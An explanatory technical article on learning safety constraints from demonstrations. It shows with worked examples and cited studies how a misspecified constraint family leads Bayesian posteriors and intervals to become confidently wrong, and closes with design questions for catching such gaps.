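# When the true constraint lies outside the learner's model: misspecified constraint families and overconfident uncertainty estimates

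## How constraints are learned from safe behaviour, and what the learner is uncertain about

Constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what it must not do from the behaviour of someone who already acts acceptably. For example, a program might use recordings of human drivers to infer how close one car may come to another, even if no driver ever states the rule. Most of this research is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Constrained inverse optimal control, a related field in control engineering, addresses the same problem with different mathematics. Some methods in both fields also estimate the uncertainty in the constraint they infer, and the meaning of that estimate depends on choices the designer made before seeing any data.

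### The constrained decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model of acting over time. It consists of states (for example, a car's position and speed), the actions available in each state, the probabilities of reaching each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. An agent picks actions to maximize its total reward. The constrained version adds a forbidden set of state-action combinations that must never occur, whatever their reward.

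Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a generic model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one particular car on one particular road, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the engine can produce at most 4 m/s². The forbidden set includes everything above either limit, though one limit is legal and the other physical.

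These are hard constraints, as most safety rules are. A soft constraint assigns a cost to states and actions and caps the expected total, so a rare, high-cost lapse is acceptable as long as the average stays under the cap.

Engineers can sometimes write constraints by hand, but some are hard to specify. The safe gap between two cars merging on a highway, for example, changes with speed, traffic and weather, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and nobody has a simple formula for it. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) argues for learning constraints because writing them by hand is slow and error-prone, and because some of them differ from user to user.

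The reason to learn a constraint rather than a penalty in the reward is that constraints carry over better to new tasks. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short route earns a reward of 10 and a longer one earns 9, yet the expert always takes the longer one. Either a ban on the short route or a penalty on it of slightly more than 1 would explain this. If the longer route earns somewhat less than 9 in a new setting, the penalty may no longer be big enough to keep the agent off the short route, but the ban still holds.

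### Inference in four steps

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal. The lower one is quicker, but a lion sits on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator in which the program trains has no lion. A program that only maximises reward learns to use the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. A program that also considers the expert's detour can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, without knowing what.

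The designer first chooses features and a constraint family. Features are the measured quantities used to define constraints, such as speed, distance to a person, or which bridge the agent is on. The constraint family, or hypothesis class, is the set of candidate constraints the learner considers. In Scobee and Sastry's family, each candidate forbids one state, one action, or anything that produces a given feature. Their method combines several candidates if one is not enough.

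Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable. If every possible set of states and actions were a candidate constraint, and candidates were scored only on fit to the data, the best-scoring one would always forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. The learner would have memorised the demonstrations and learned nothing about other states and actions. So the designer has to rule out some candidates or score them lower, for instance by drawing up a library of plausible constraints or penalising large ones, and this risks ruling out the true constraint.

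Next come two assumptions about the demonstrator. The nominal reward is the task objective that the demonstrator is assumed to pursue within the constraint, such as reaching the goal quickly. The demonstrator model is the rule that links a constraint to the behaviour of someone who obeys it. In Scobee and Sastry's version, paths that break the constraint C have probability zero, and every other path has probability

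P(path | C) = exp(β · R(path)) / Z(C)

Here R is the total reward of the path, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β · R) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the best available path: at zero the choice is random, and at very high values it is nearly perfect. (The formula is exact only where each action has a predictable result.)

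The learner can then score each candidate by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were the true constraint. If there are several independent demonstrations, the learner multiplies their probabilities. A candidate that forbids anything the demonstrator did scores zero. The demonstrated paths have the same rewards under all the remaining candidates, so their scores differ only through Z(C), and the candidate with the smallest Z(C) scores highest. This candidate rules out the most high-reward paths that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't.

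Suppose the lower bridge earns 10, the upper bridge earns 9, β is 1, and there are no other routes. If nothing were off limits, the demonstrator would take the upper bridge about 27% of the time, and ten upper crossings out of ten would have a probability of about two in a million. The same ten crossings have a probability of 1 if the lower bridge is off limits and 0 if the upper bridge is off limits.

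Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood constraint inference produces a single answer. It adds the best-scoring simple constraint, then the next best, and stops when another addition hardly improves the match between predicted and observed paths. They tried it on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, with the floor divided into one-foot squares. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three free ones.

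Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead report a posterior, which gives the probability of each constraint in the family after seeing the data. The learner multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. With equal priors on the three bridge candidates, "lower bridge off limits" has a posterior probability of 79% after one crossing and 99.9998% after ten. A learner with a posterior can ask for demonstrations where it is unsure, or plan cautiously against several constraints at once.

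The neural-network version by Anwar and colleagues replaces the list of candidates with a network that maps a state and an action to a number between 0 and 1 for whether the pair is permitted. This handles continuous quantities and needs no formula for how the world responds to actions. The family of possible constraints is then far larger, but it still excludes rules that depend on what happened earlier, unless the state records that history, because the network's only inputs are the current state and action.

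Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to be free of violations, because a single violation would give the true constraint a likelihood of zero. Papadimitriou and Brown use a different likelihood that can also learn from unsafe behaviour. It scores each candidate constraint by how well it accounts for people's rankings of good, bad and very bad demonstrations.

A learner can also express confidence without probabilities. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, keep every constraint in the family under which the demonstrations satisfy the mathematical conditions for local optimality (roughly, that no small permitted change would have improved them). The guaranteed-safe set contains the states that are safe under every remaining constraint, and the guaranteed-unsafe set contains those that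 are unsafe under every remaining constraint. The method labels all other states "unsure".

### Which constraint, and whether any

A learner is often uncertain which constraint in its family is correct, because the same behaviour usually fits several. Liu and colleagues draw three different forbidden regions that explain the same set of paths equally well. More demonstrations, or more varied ones, reduce this uncertainty.

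In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose a confidence level, say 90%, and aim to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The constraint is very strict when there are few demonstrations and loosens as more are added. This improves on earlier Bayesian methods, which, they note, tended to return only the average constraint, with no measure of confidence. But they describe the uncertainty they model as the kind that comes from having limited data.

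Being unsure which constraint in the family is correct is different from doubting that any of them is. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but distance to the table is not among the robot's features. Bobu and colleagues argue that even methods that track a full distribution over objectives treat the push as evidence about which objective is correct, and do not allow for the possibility that none is. Their work concerns objectives in general, but the same point applies to constraints.

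The reason is in the arithmetic. For a candidate C and data D,

P(C | D) = P(D | C) · P(C) / Σ P(D | C′) · P(C′)

where the sum runs over every C′ in the family. The posterior probabilities therefore add up to one whatever the data are. If every candidate explains the data a thousand times worse than it should, the factor of a thousand appears above and below the line and cancels. A constraint outside the family has no term in the sum, and no amount of data can give it one.

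If the lion in the bridge example moves to the upper bridge, the expert crosses by the lower one, because the expert's rule has always been to avoid whichever bridge has the lion. The learner, however, has no feature for lions. This one crossing rules out "lower bridge off limits", and the earlier crossings had already ruled out "upper bridge off limits". Only "nothing is off limits" remains, so its posterior probability is exactly 1. The posterior does not show that the first ten crossings had a probability of only two in a million under that candidate.

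Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, make the same point about statistics in general. They write that the idealised Bayesian agent "is certain that some θ is the exact and complete truth", where θ is a member of the agent's model family. The scientist using the model has no such certainty. In their view, checking whether the model fits is a separate task from calculating a posterior.

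A constraint family is misspecified if it does not contain the true constraint, and so is a demonstrator model that is wrong about how people behave. By a strict standard, almost every model is misspecified. Gelman and Shalizi say that in social science they have never seen a model that comes close to containing the whole truth. Bobu and colleagues use a looser standard and worry about cases where what the person wants is far from every candidate. For safety, it is probably more useful to ask only whether the learned constraint is wrong about states the system will reach, and in which direction.

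It matters a good deal whether a learned constraint forbids too much or permits too much, and either can happen even when the family contains the true constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares two methods on a simulated four-legged robot whose position must not fall below −3.0. The constraint family was "not below θ", which includes the true limit. One method set the limit at −2.05, forbidding safe positions between −3.0 and −2.05, and the other set it at −3.99, permitting unsafe positions between −3.99 and −3.0.

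In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) find that constraint learning typically produces constraints that are too strict, forbidding whatever the expert happened not to do. The resulting detours, refusals and unfinished tasks are undesirable, but people can see them and complain.

If a learned constraint wrongly permits an unsafe state, the error stays hidden until the system enters that state, and the reward tends to lead it there. Learners infer constraints from high-reward paths that the expert did not take, so a gap in the learned constraint is likely to lie on such a path. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues planned routes with learned constraints and measured how often the routes violated the true constraint. Violations occurred in 14% to 21% of time steps with an earlier method, depending on the maze, and in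 4% to 9% with their own. A planner given the true constraint still violated it in 0% to 6% of time steps because the controller following the route clipped corners, so not all of the remaining violations come from errors in learning.

A learner that permits too much gives false assurance when it also states high confidence. It reports that an action is almost certainly safe, but the action violates the true constraint. If the learner had reported that it was unsure, a person or a cautious planner could have stepped in. In the bridge example, the posterior gives no reason to step in because it rates both bridges as safe with probability 1. A planner that relies on it will take the quicker lower bridge every day, including the day the lion comes back.

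## Why a posterior can become certain of a wrong constraint

In the bridge example, the learner became certain because the expert's crossings ruled out two of its three candidates. A posterior can also come close to certainty about a wrong constraint without ruling anything out, if that constraint fits slightly better than the other candidates and there is enough data.

### How the odds build up

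Take two candidate constraints, A and B, and n independent observations x₁ to xₙ. Dividing Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B gets rid of the sum over the family, and taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum:

log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ | A) / p(xᵢ | B)]

The left side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right comes from the prior and doesn't change as data arrives. Each observation adds one term to the sum. That term is positive if the observation is more likely under A than under B, and negative if it is less likely.

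In the long run, the sum depends on the average size of its terms, and this average is over what the demonstrators really do, whether or not any candidate describes it. Write p₀(x) for the true probability of observation x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a candidate C from the truth is

K(C) = Σ p₀(x) · log [p₀(x) / p(x | C)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if C predicts the true probabilities exactly and positive otherwise. The average term in the log odds works out as K(B) − K(A), because p₀ cancels, so for large n

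log posterior odds of A over B ≈ log prior odds + n · [K(B) − K(A)]

Here, the speed at which the learner becomes certain depends only on the gap between the two divergences, however badly both candidates fit.

Suppose a robot watches people walk to a canteen by one of two corridors. Overall, 60% go left, because people avoid the right-hand corridor when a trolley blocks it. The robot has no feature for trolleys. Candidate A penalises the right-hand corridor and predicts that 80% of people go left. Candidate B penalises the left-hand corridor and predicts 30%. Both are wrong, but K(A) is about 0.105 and K(B) about 0.192, so each person adds an average of 0.087 to the log odds in favour of A. After 1,000 people, the odds are typically around 10³⁸ to one.

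With less data, chance can determine which constraint the posterior favours. One person going left multiplies the odds for A by 2.7, and one going right divides them by 3.5. After 100 people the log odds for A average 8.7, but their standard deviation is 11, so about one run in four favours B. The odds are about 800,000 to one for B if 50 of the 100 go left, and over 400 million to one for A if 65 do. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents this behaviour in real applications from economics and neuroscience, where the posterior often concentrates on one model when other measures of fit don't strongly favour any, and a moderate change in the data can move it to another. In our example, the average log odds grow in proportion to the number of people, n, and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so by 1,000 people the posterior favours A in more than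 99% of runs.

### Where the posterior ends up

Most constraint families have many more than two members, often infinitely many. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior over such a family eventually stays within a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the family, the prior and the true distribution of the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) restates this result in terms of divergence, with the posterior eventually concentrating on the members of the family closest to the truth.

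If there is just one closest member, it is the best-fitting wrong constraint, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the counterpart of the true parameter in ordinary estimation theory. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions for the posterior to collapse onto a single point, without assuming that the model is true.

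*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version that also covers very large families, for independent observations from a single source. To state its conditions in terms of constraints, call the best-fitting member of the family C*.

- The divergence K(C*) must be finite, so C* cannot forbid anything the demonstrators do. (There is also a technical condition: the average of p(x | C) / p(x | C*) over the true data must be finite for every C in the family.)
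- The prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of C*, however small.
- The family must not be too complex. Roughly, a limited number of groups must be enough to cover the candidates that differ from C*, with the data able to tell each group apart from C*.

Then, for any fixed distance, the total posterior probability of the candidates further than that from C* tends to zero. The conditions do not require the true constraint to be in the family.

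The first condition fails if every candidate forbids something that the demonstrators sometimes do. Eventually every likelihood is zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and the program produces an error that somebody will probably notice. If the family includes a sufficiently permissive candidate, this error never occurs, and that candidate ends up with all the probability once the others are ruled out, as "nothing is off limits" did when the lion moved.

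Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave a simpler proof and examples in which prior probability near C* is not enough by itself. They also extended the result to independent observations from different sources, which is relevant to constraint learning because demonstrations often have different starting points and goals. They call this extension preliminary.

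The case is harder when a robot acts on its learned constraint and then receives corrections, because its observations depend on its actions. For such learners, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* shows that the posterior concentrates on candidates that fit nearly as well as possible given the mix of actions taken so far. If that mix changes, the best-fitting constraint can change too.

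Approximate methods have the same problem. Variational Bayes replaces a posterior that is impractical to compute with the nearest distribution of a simpler type. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that with enough data the approximation centres on the same divergence-minimising value as the exact posterior.

These results all describe long-run behavior under stated conditions. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) discusses misspecified models whose posterior does not concentrate near the best-fitting value as expected, and fixes that give the data less weight.

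### When two wrong constraints fit equally well

If A and B are equally far from the truth, K(B) − K(A) is zero and the log odds have no tendency to move either way. The posterior still usually moves away from 50:50, because the random terms add up and the size of their total typically grows in proportion to √n.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example with normal distributions of variance 1. The true mean is 0, but the family allows only means of −1 or below and 1 or above, so −1 and 1 tie for the best fit. If we keep only those two means, each observation x adds 2x to the log odds of 1 over −1, and after 100 observations the total has a standard deviation of 20. In about four data sets out of five, one of the means then has a posterior probability above 99%, and the two are equally likely to be the favored one. After 10,000 observations, one mean exceeds 99% in about 98% of data sets.

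When finitely many members tie, Kleijn and van der Vaart prove only that the posterior concentrates near the tied set, under conditions like those above. Berk had already found an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over the set. Kleijn and van der Vaart call their own example somewhat artificial, but Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found the same behaviour in a practical problem. Biologists had noticed that Bayesian methods produce spuriously high probabilities for evolutionary trees from large data sets. Yang and Zhu show that when the competing models are equally wrong, large data sets can lead to full support for one of them.

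Another kind of tie, probably more common in constraint learning, occurs when two candidate constraints give the same probability to everything the demonstrators do. The odds between them then stay at their prior value, however much data arrives. If one candidate permits an action that nobody demonstrates and the other forbids it, the choice between them depends entirely on the designer's prior.

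### Why the intervals have the wrong width

People who use a posterior often want an interval, such as "the speed limit is between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s with 95% probability". If the family contains the truth and varies smoothly with its parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies such intervals. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution, and a 95% interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated data sets. An interval's coverage is how often it contains the value it is meant to contain.

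Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the family does not contain the truth. Let θ stand for the parameters of the constraint, θ* for their best-fitting value and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate. Two matrices matter:

V = the second derivatives of the divergence K(θ) at θ*

J = the average of s·sᵀ over the true data, where s is the gradient of log p(x | θ) at θ*

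V measures how sharply the fit gets worse as θ moves away from θ*. J measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. The posterior is still approximately normal and centred on θ̂, but its covariance differs from the covariance that θ̂ really has across repeated data sets:

covariance of the posterior = V⁻¹ / n

covariance of θ̂ = V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

The second expression is the sandwich formula. The result requires a single best-fitting value in the interior of the parameter space, an invertible V, a prior density that is continuous and positive around θ*, and a posterior whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

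If the family contains the truth, V and J are equal and the sandwich covariance reduces to V⁻¹ / n. Otherwise V and J usually differ, but the posterior's width still depends on V alone, as if the two were equal.

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes normal data with variance 1, but the real variance is σ², so V is 1 and J is σ². The model's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the sample average, but 95% coverage requires 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval's coverage is 67%, and if σ is 5, about 30%. If σ is one half, the interval is too wide and its coverage is 99.99%. More data does not change these percentages, because both widths shrink at the same rate. Coverage approaches 0 as σ grows and 1 as σ shrinks toward 0.

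In *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023) call an interval well calibrated if, with enough data, it contains θ* as often as its stated probability implies. That is a modest standard for a safety system, because θ* is only the best-fitting of the wrong values. If the true limit is somewhere else, even well-calibrated intervals shrink around θ* as data accumulate, and their coverage of the true limit falls towards zero.

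Chib, Shin and Simoni (2021), in *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models*, measured coverage in a simulation. A conditional moment model specifies what certain averages must be for each value of the inputs and leaves the rest of the distribution open. The data followed a line with intercept 1 and slope 1, plus skewed noise. The misspecified model fixed the intercept at 0.5 and estimated only the slope. Over 100 repetitions, its nominal 90% intervals had 86% coverage with 250 observations and 80% with 1,000. With the correct intercept, coverage was 91% and about 90%, respectively.

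With only 100 repetitions, each of these figures has a standard error of three or four percentage points. The 86% could therefore be due to chance, but the 80% is harder to explain that way. These intervals missed too often even though the best-fitting slope they were estimating was 1.004, almost the same as the true slope of 1.

### Drivers on wet floors

Suppose a learner watches people drive delivery carts around a hospital. On each trip, the driver chooses a speed uniformly between zero and a limit, which is 2 m/s on dry floors and 1 m/s on wet ones. The learner records speeds but has no feature for wetness. Each constraint in its family is a single limit c for all floors, and its prior over c is flat. In its demonstrator model, drivers choose speeds uniformly up to their limit, which is correct.

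Under a limit c, each recorded speed has a probability density of 1/c if it is no higher than c, and zero if it is higher. After 100 trips, 80 on dry floors and 20 on wet ones, with a top recorded speed of 2.0 m/s, the posterior density is proportional to c⁻¹⁰⁰ above 2.0 and is zero below it. Integrating gives

P(c > 2.1) = (2.0 / 2.1)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.008

The 95% interval runs from 2.00 to 2.06 m/s, which is an excellent estimate of the limit on dry floors. But the constraint family applies the same limit to every floor, and every limit with nonzero posterior probability permits 1.5 m/s. The learner is therefore certain that 1.5 m/s is safe on a wet floor, even though that is 50% faster than the drivers' own limit there.

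Planning cautiously within the constraint family makes no difference, because even a planner that obeys the strictest limit consistent with the data will drive at up to 2.0 m/s.

The 20 wet trips are the only evidence about wet floors, and they make the learner more confident in the wrong limit. With the 80 dry trips alone, P(c > 2.1) is (2.0 / 2.1)⁷⁹, or about 2.1%. Adding the wet trips lowers it to 0.8%, because each one multiplies the density by 1/c, which favours the lowest limit not yet ruled out. The drivers slowed down because the floor was wet, but in this model a slow trip counts only as another trip no faster than 2.0.

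The best-fitting wrong constraint here is c = 2.0, with a divergence of 0.020. Lower limits have infinite divergence because drivers sometimes exceed them. If only 5% of trips were on wet floors, the divergence would be about 0.001. By this measure the family would be much closer to the truth, but a cart moving at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor would be just as dangerous. Divergence averages over what the demonstrators do, so rare conditions contribute little to it, however serious the consequences.

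A different demonstrator model would produce a different error. Suppose drivers aimed for the limit and missed it by normally distributed amounts, and the learner's model included this. The best-fitting single limit would be the average over trips, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 m/s, which is still much too fast for wet floors and needlessly slow for dry ones.

The posterior in the original example also narrows faster than the normal theory predicts. Kleijn and Knapik (2012), in *Semiparametric posterior limits under local asymptotic exponentiality*, study parameters that mark the edge of the possible data, such as the upper end of a uniform distribution. When the model is correct, the posterior for such a parameter approaches an exponential distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, not 1/√n as in the normal case. Their theorems do not cover a wrong model, but the exact calculation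 for the carts has the same form, and the average distance of c above 2.0 is roughly 2/n. Hard constraints often have such thresholds, so their posteriors may become falsely precise sooner than the normal theory suggests.

### Why more of the same data makes it worse

After three trips with a top speed of 1.4 m/s, the learner still assigns a 13% probability to a limit below 1.5. The first dry trip above 1.5 permanently rules out such a limit, for wet floors as well as dry ones. After 1,000 trips with the same top speed of 2.0, the 95% interval is 2.000 to 2.006 m/s, and P(c > 2.1) is below 10⁻²¹. More trips include more wet ones, but the learner never records which trips were wet, so the extra data only narrows its estimate around 2.0.

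A large data set also makes a mistake slower to correct. Suppose the people in the canteen example start behaving exactly as candidate B predicts. If the robot has already watched 100 people, it typically has to watch about 15 more before the odds return to even. If it has watched 1,000, it has to watch about 150 more. For the carts, no number of later trips can raise the probability of a limit below 2.0 above zero, because a likelihood of zero stays zero.

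### When misspecification is harmless

A misspecified model can still estimate the quantity of interest correctly. For example, regression models often assume normal errors when the real errors have another shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian learner making this assumption still finds the correct relationship between inputs and outputs. Wu and Martin mention a similar result for exponential families, which include standard distributions such as the normal and the Poisson. The best-fitting member of the family has the same mean as the true distribution even if its shape is wrong. However, they warn that the stated uncertainty can be wrong even when the best-fitting value is the one the user wants, with coverage arbitrarily far from the advertised level.

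A variation on the carts shows both effects. Suppose all floors are dry and the limit is 2 m/s, but drivers prefer to go slowly, so the probability density of their speeds falls linearly from its maximum at zero to nothing at 2 m/s. The learner still assumes uniform speeds. Its best-fitting limit is the correct 2 m/s, and the posterior converges to it with enough trips. But drivers rarely go near the limit, and after 100 trips the top recorded speed is typically about 1.83 m/s. The 95% interval then runs from 1.83 to 1.89 m/s and misses the true limit. Over repeated sets of 100 trips, only about 9% of such intervals contain the true limit. The error is on the safe side, because the cart goes a little slower than it needs to.

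The original wet-floor posterior is also harmless as long as the cart works only on dry floors. If the hospital later sends the cart to a loading bay where rain comes in, the same posterior becomes dangerous.

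## Ways a constraint family can exclude the true constraint

The hospital learner was bound to be wrong about wet floors before it was given any trip data. A designer can catch many mistakes like this at that stage by asking the questions below.

| What may be wrong | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is missing | Can two situations look the same to the system when one is safe and the other is not? | Wax just below and just above its temperature limit, seen through an ordinary camera |
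| The shape is wrong | Does any single constraint in the family get a handful of obvious cases right? | Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but the family makes it grow in proportion to speed |
| The limit depends on context | Would the limit change with the place, the time, the load or the people present? | One speed limit for wet and dry floors |
| The machine is different | Will the system that obeys the constraint brake and turn like the one that demonstrated it? | A truck that uses a constraint learned from cars |
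| The demonstrator had other reasons | If nothing were forbidden, would people still avoid this? | A longer route with a better view |

Answering the questions requires someone who knows the task well. A family may still be good enough despite a worrying answer if the system will never meet the case in question, as with the cart that stays on dry floors.

### A missing variable

Every constraint in the family treats two situations with the same feature values the same way, so if only one of them is safe, no constraint in the family can classify both correctly. The variable that distinguishes them may be missing because the designer left it out or because none of the system's sensors can measure it.

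*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies missing sensors on a real robot arm. The arm used a latent world model, a neural network that compresses sensor readings into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how they will change when the robot acts. The constraint was a classifier that marks latent states as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained it on labelled failures rather than inferring it from demonstrations, but the difficulty is the same either way, because a constraint can only use what the latent state contains.

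In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from going above 72°C. Its wrist carried a colour camera and an infrared camera. A safety filter could override the robot's default behaviour, which was to leave the pan where it was. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it used both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 when it used only the colour camera. On average, the colour-only filter took over before the wax reached the limit, but its learned recovery action usually left the pan on the hotplate.

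In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. A camera can detect a spill but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The researchers had the robot tilt a full bottle in 50 trials and checked the failure probability the model had predicted for each movement that caused a spill. With only the camera, the prediction was below 20% for more than half of these movements. When the robot also had a touch sensor on its finger, the prediction was that low only once.

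Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap because the observations don't show whether the robot is currently violating the constraint. The rice problem is a prediction gap because the observations show a violation when it happens but can't be used to predict it reliably.

They also propose a way to measure an estimation gap, for designers who can collect some labelled examples. Let Y be the label (safe or unsafe) and X the observation. Their mutual information is

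I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. Dividing by H(Y) gives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated a lower bound on this score by training a simple classifier to predict the label from the encoded observation. In the wax task, the colour camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80. Accuracy was much less revealing. The colour-camera classifier was right 87% of the time, presumably because most of the examples were safe.

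In the rice task, the colour camera scored 0.96 because a spill is easy to see, so a high score doesn't rule out a prediction gap. The researchers looked for one by running each model 16 steps ahead and comparing its predicted label with the real outcome. Both rice models did well overall, but when they disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times out of four. Both tests need labelled failures, so they can only find gaps in a constraint that somebody already thought of.

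In the wax task, the researchers found that the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The new model received colour images but had to predict infrared images as well. Its mutual information score was no better, at 0.15, because a colour camera can't measure temperature. But the filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, apparently because the model had learned what lifting does. The filter acted earlier than necessary, and at less consistent temperatures than the one with both cameras.

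For the rice, they kept the model unchanged and adjusted a shield that blocks a movement if the predicted probability of a spill is above a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on the 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through about 12% of the pours that would cause a spill. The threshold was 2% for the camera alone and 24% for the camera with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, both shields allowed 14% of pours. With an empty bottle, the shield with touch allowed 60%, but the camera-only shield allowed only 18%.

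The camera-only shield can't tell full bottles from empty ones, so it treated them almost alike. Calibration brought its spill rate close to the target, but only by blocking most of the harmless pours too.

### The wrong shape, or a limit that depends on context

A family can have the right variables and combine them in the wrong way. Suppose a delivery robot brakes at 1 m/s². From a speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is half a metre at 1 m/s and two metres at 2 m/s. Its human operators always keep at least this distance from people, and sometimes exactly this distance. The learner records both speed and distance d, but every constraint in its family has the form

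d ≥ k · v

The learned constraint has to permit everything the operators did, so k can't be larger than the smallest ratio of distance to speed in the data. When operators drive at the limit, this ratio is v/2, so the slowest trips determine k. If the slowest trips were at 1 m/s, the learner chooses k = 0.5, the strictest value that the data allow. The robot is then allowed to drive at 2 m/s one metre from a person. If it brakes then, it will still be going at 1.4 m/s when it reaches them.

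More data from the same operators won't help, because k can only fall as slower trips are added. In general, a constraint of the wrong shape that permits every safe demonstration must also permit some behavior that nobody demonstrated, and some of that behavior may be unsafe. A family that describes an irregular obstacle with too few boxes has the same problem.

The designer could have found this error without any data by writing down a few cases with obvious answers and checking whether any constraint in the family gets them all right. Driving at 1 m/s half a metre from a person is safe, which requires k to be at most 0.5. Driving at 2 m/s a metre and a half away is unsafe, which requires k to be more than 0.75. No value of k meets both requirements. Extreme cases are the most useful, since constraints with different shapes often agree in the middle of the range.

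A family can exclude a constraint that depends on context even when the system has the right sensor. If the hospital fits its carts with a wetness sensor but keeps a family of single speed limits, the learner still can't set a lower limit for wet floors. The designer has to check both that the system records a variable and that the constraints can use it. Designers can easily miss rules about earlier events in this way, such as "wash before entering the ward if you have handled waste".

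Fixing the constraint's shape in advance makes learning much easier. Zhang and colleagues gave their method the correct formula for the constraint with one unknown number, plus a single demonstration. It recovered the number to within 0.02 for three of four simulated robots, all but the four-legged one. In the study's four mazes, they used a neural network with no fixed formula. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 71% of their combined area, compared with 43% and 38% for two earlier methods. The robot result is impressive, but it depends on the designer knowing the right formula and doesn't show what happens if the formula is wrong.

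### A constraint that belongs to one machine

Careful drivers don't just avoid hitting trees. They also avoid driving towards a tree so fast that they can't stop. Control engineers distinguish between the failure set, which contains the states that already violate the constraint, and the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. The tube includes the failure set and usually much more. A car one metre from a tree at 100 km/h is in the tube but not yet in the failure set. (The formal definition assumes that disturbances such as wind do their worst.)

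Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint learners tend to recover the tube. Their argument starts with a lemma about two experts who have the same objective. One avoids the failure set, and the other avoids the whole tube. The lemma proves that the same policies are optimal for both:

- A policy that never enters the failure set can't enter the tube either, because failure is inevitable from there.
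- A policy that never enters the tube can't enter the failure set, because the failure set is part of the tube.

The two experts therefore choose from exactly the same policies, and safe demonstrations alone can't reveal which set an expert had in mind.

Their theorem then describes what an idealised learner would find:

1. The learner begins with no constraint and trains a policy to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus ensures that this policy sometimes visits every state.
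2. The expert maximises the same quantity but avoids the failure set. By the lemma, the expert never enters the tube. Because of the bonus, the expert sometimes visits every state outside it.
3. The learner then trains the best possible classifier to tell its own states from the expert's. The classifier's output for a state s is log [ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)], where ρ is how often each of them visits s.
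4. This output is infinite where the expert never goes and finite everywhere else, so the states that the learner forbids are exactly the tube.

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, an expert who covers the whole safe region, and a family that contains every possible function of the state. Demonstrations of many different tasks make full coverage more realistic, but the assumption about the family is harder to meet. The tube usually depends on speed and direction even if the failure set depends only on position, so a family of constraints that only forbid positions may be able to represent the tree but not the tube.

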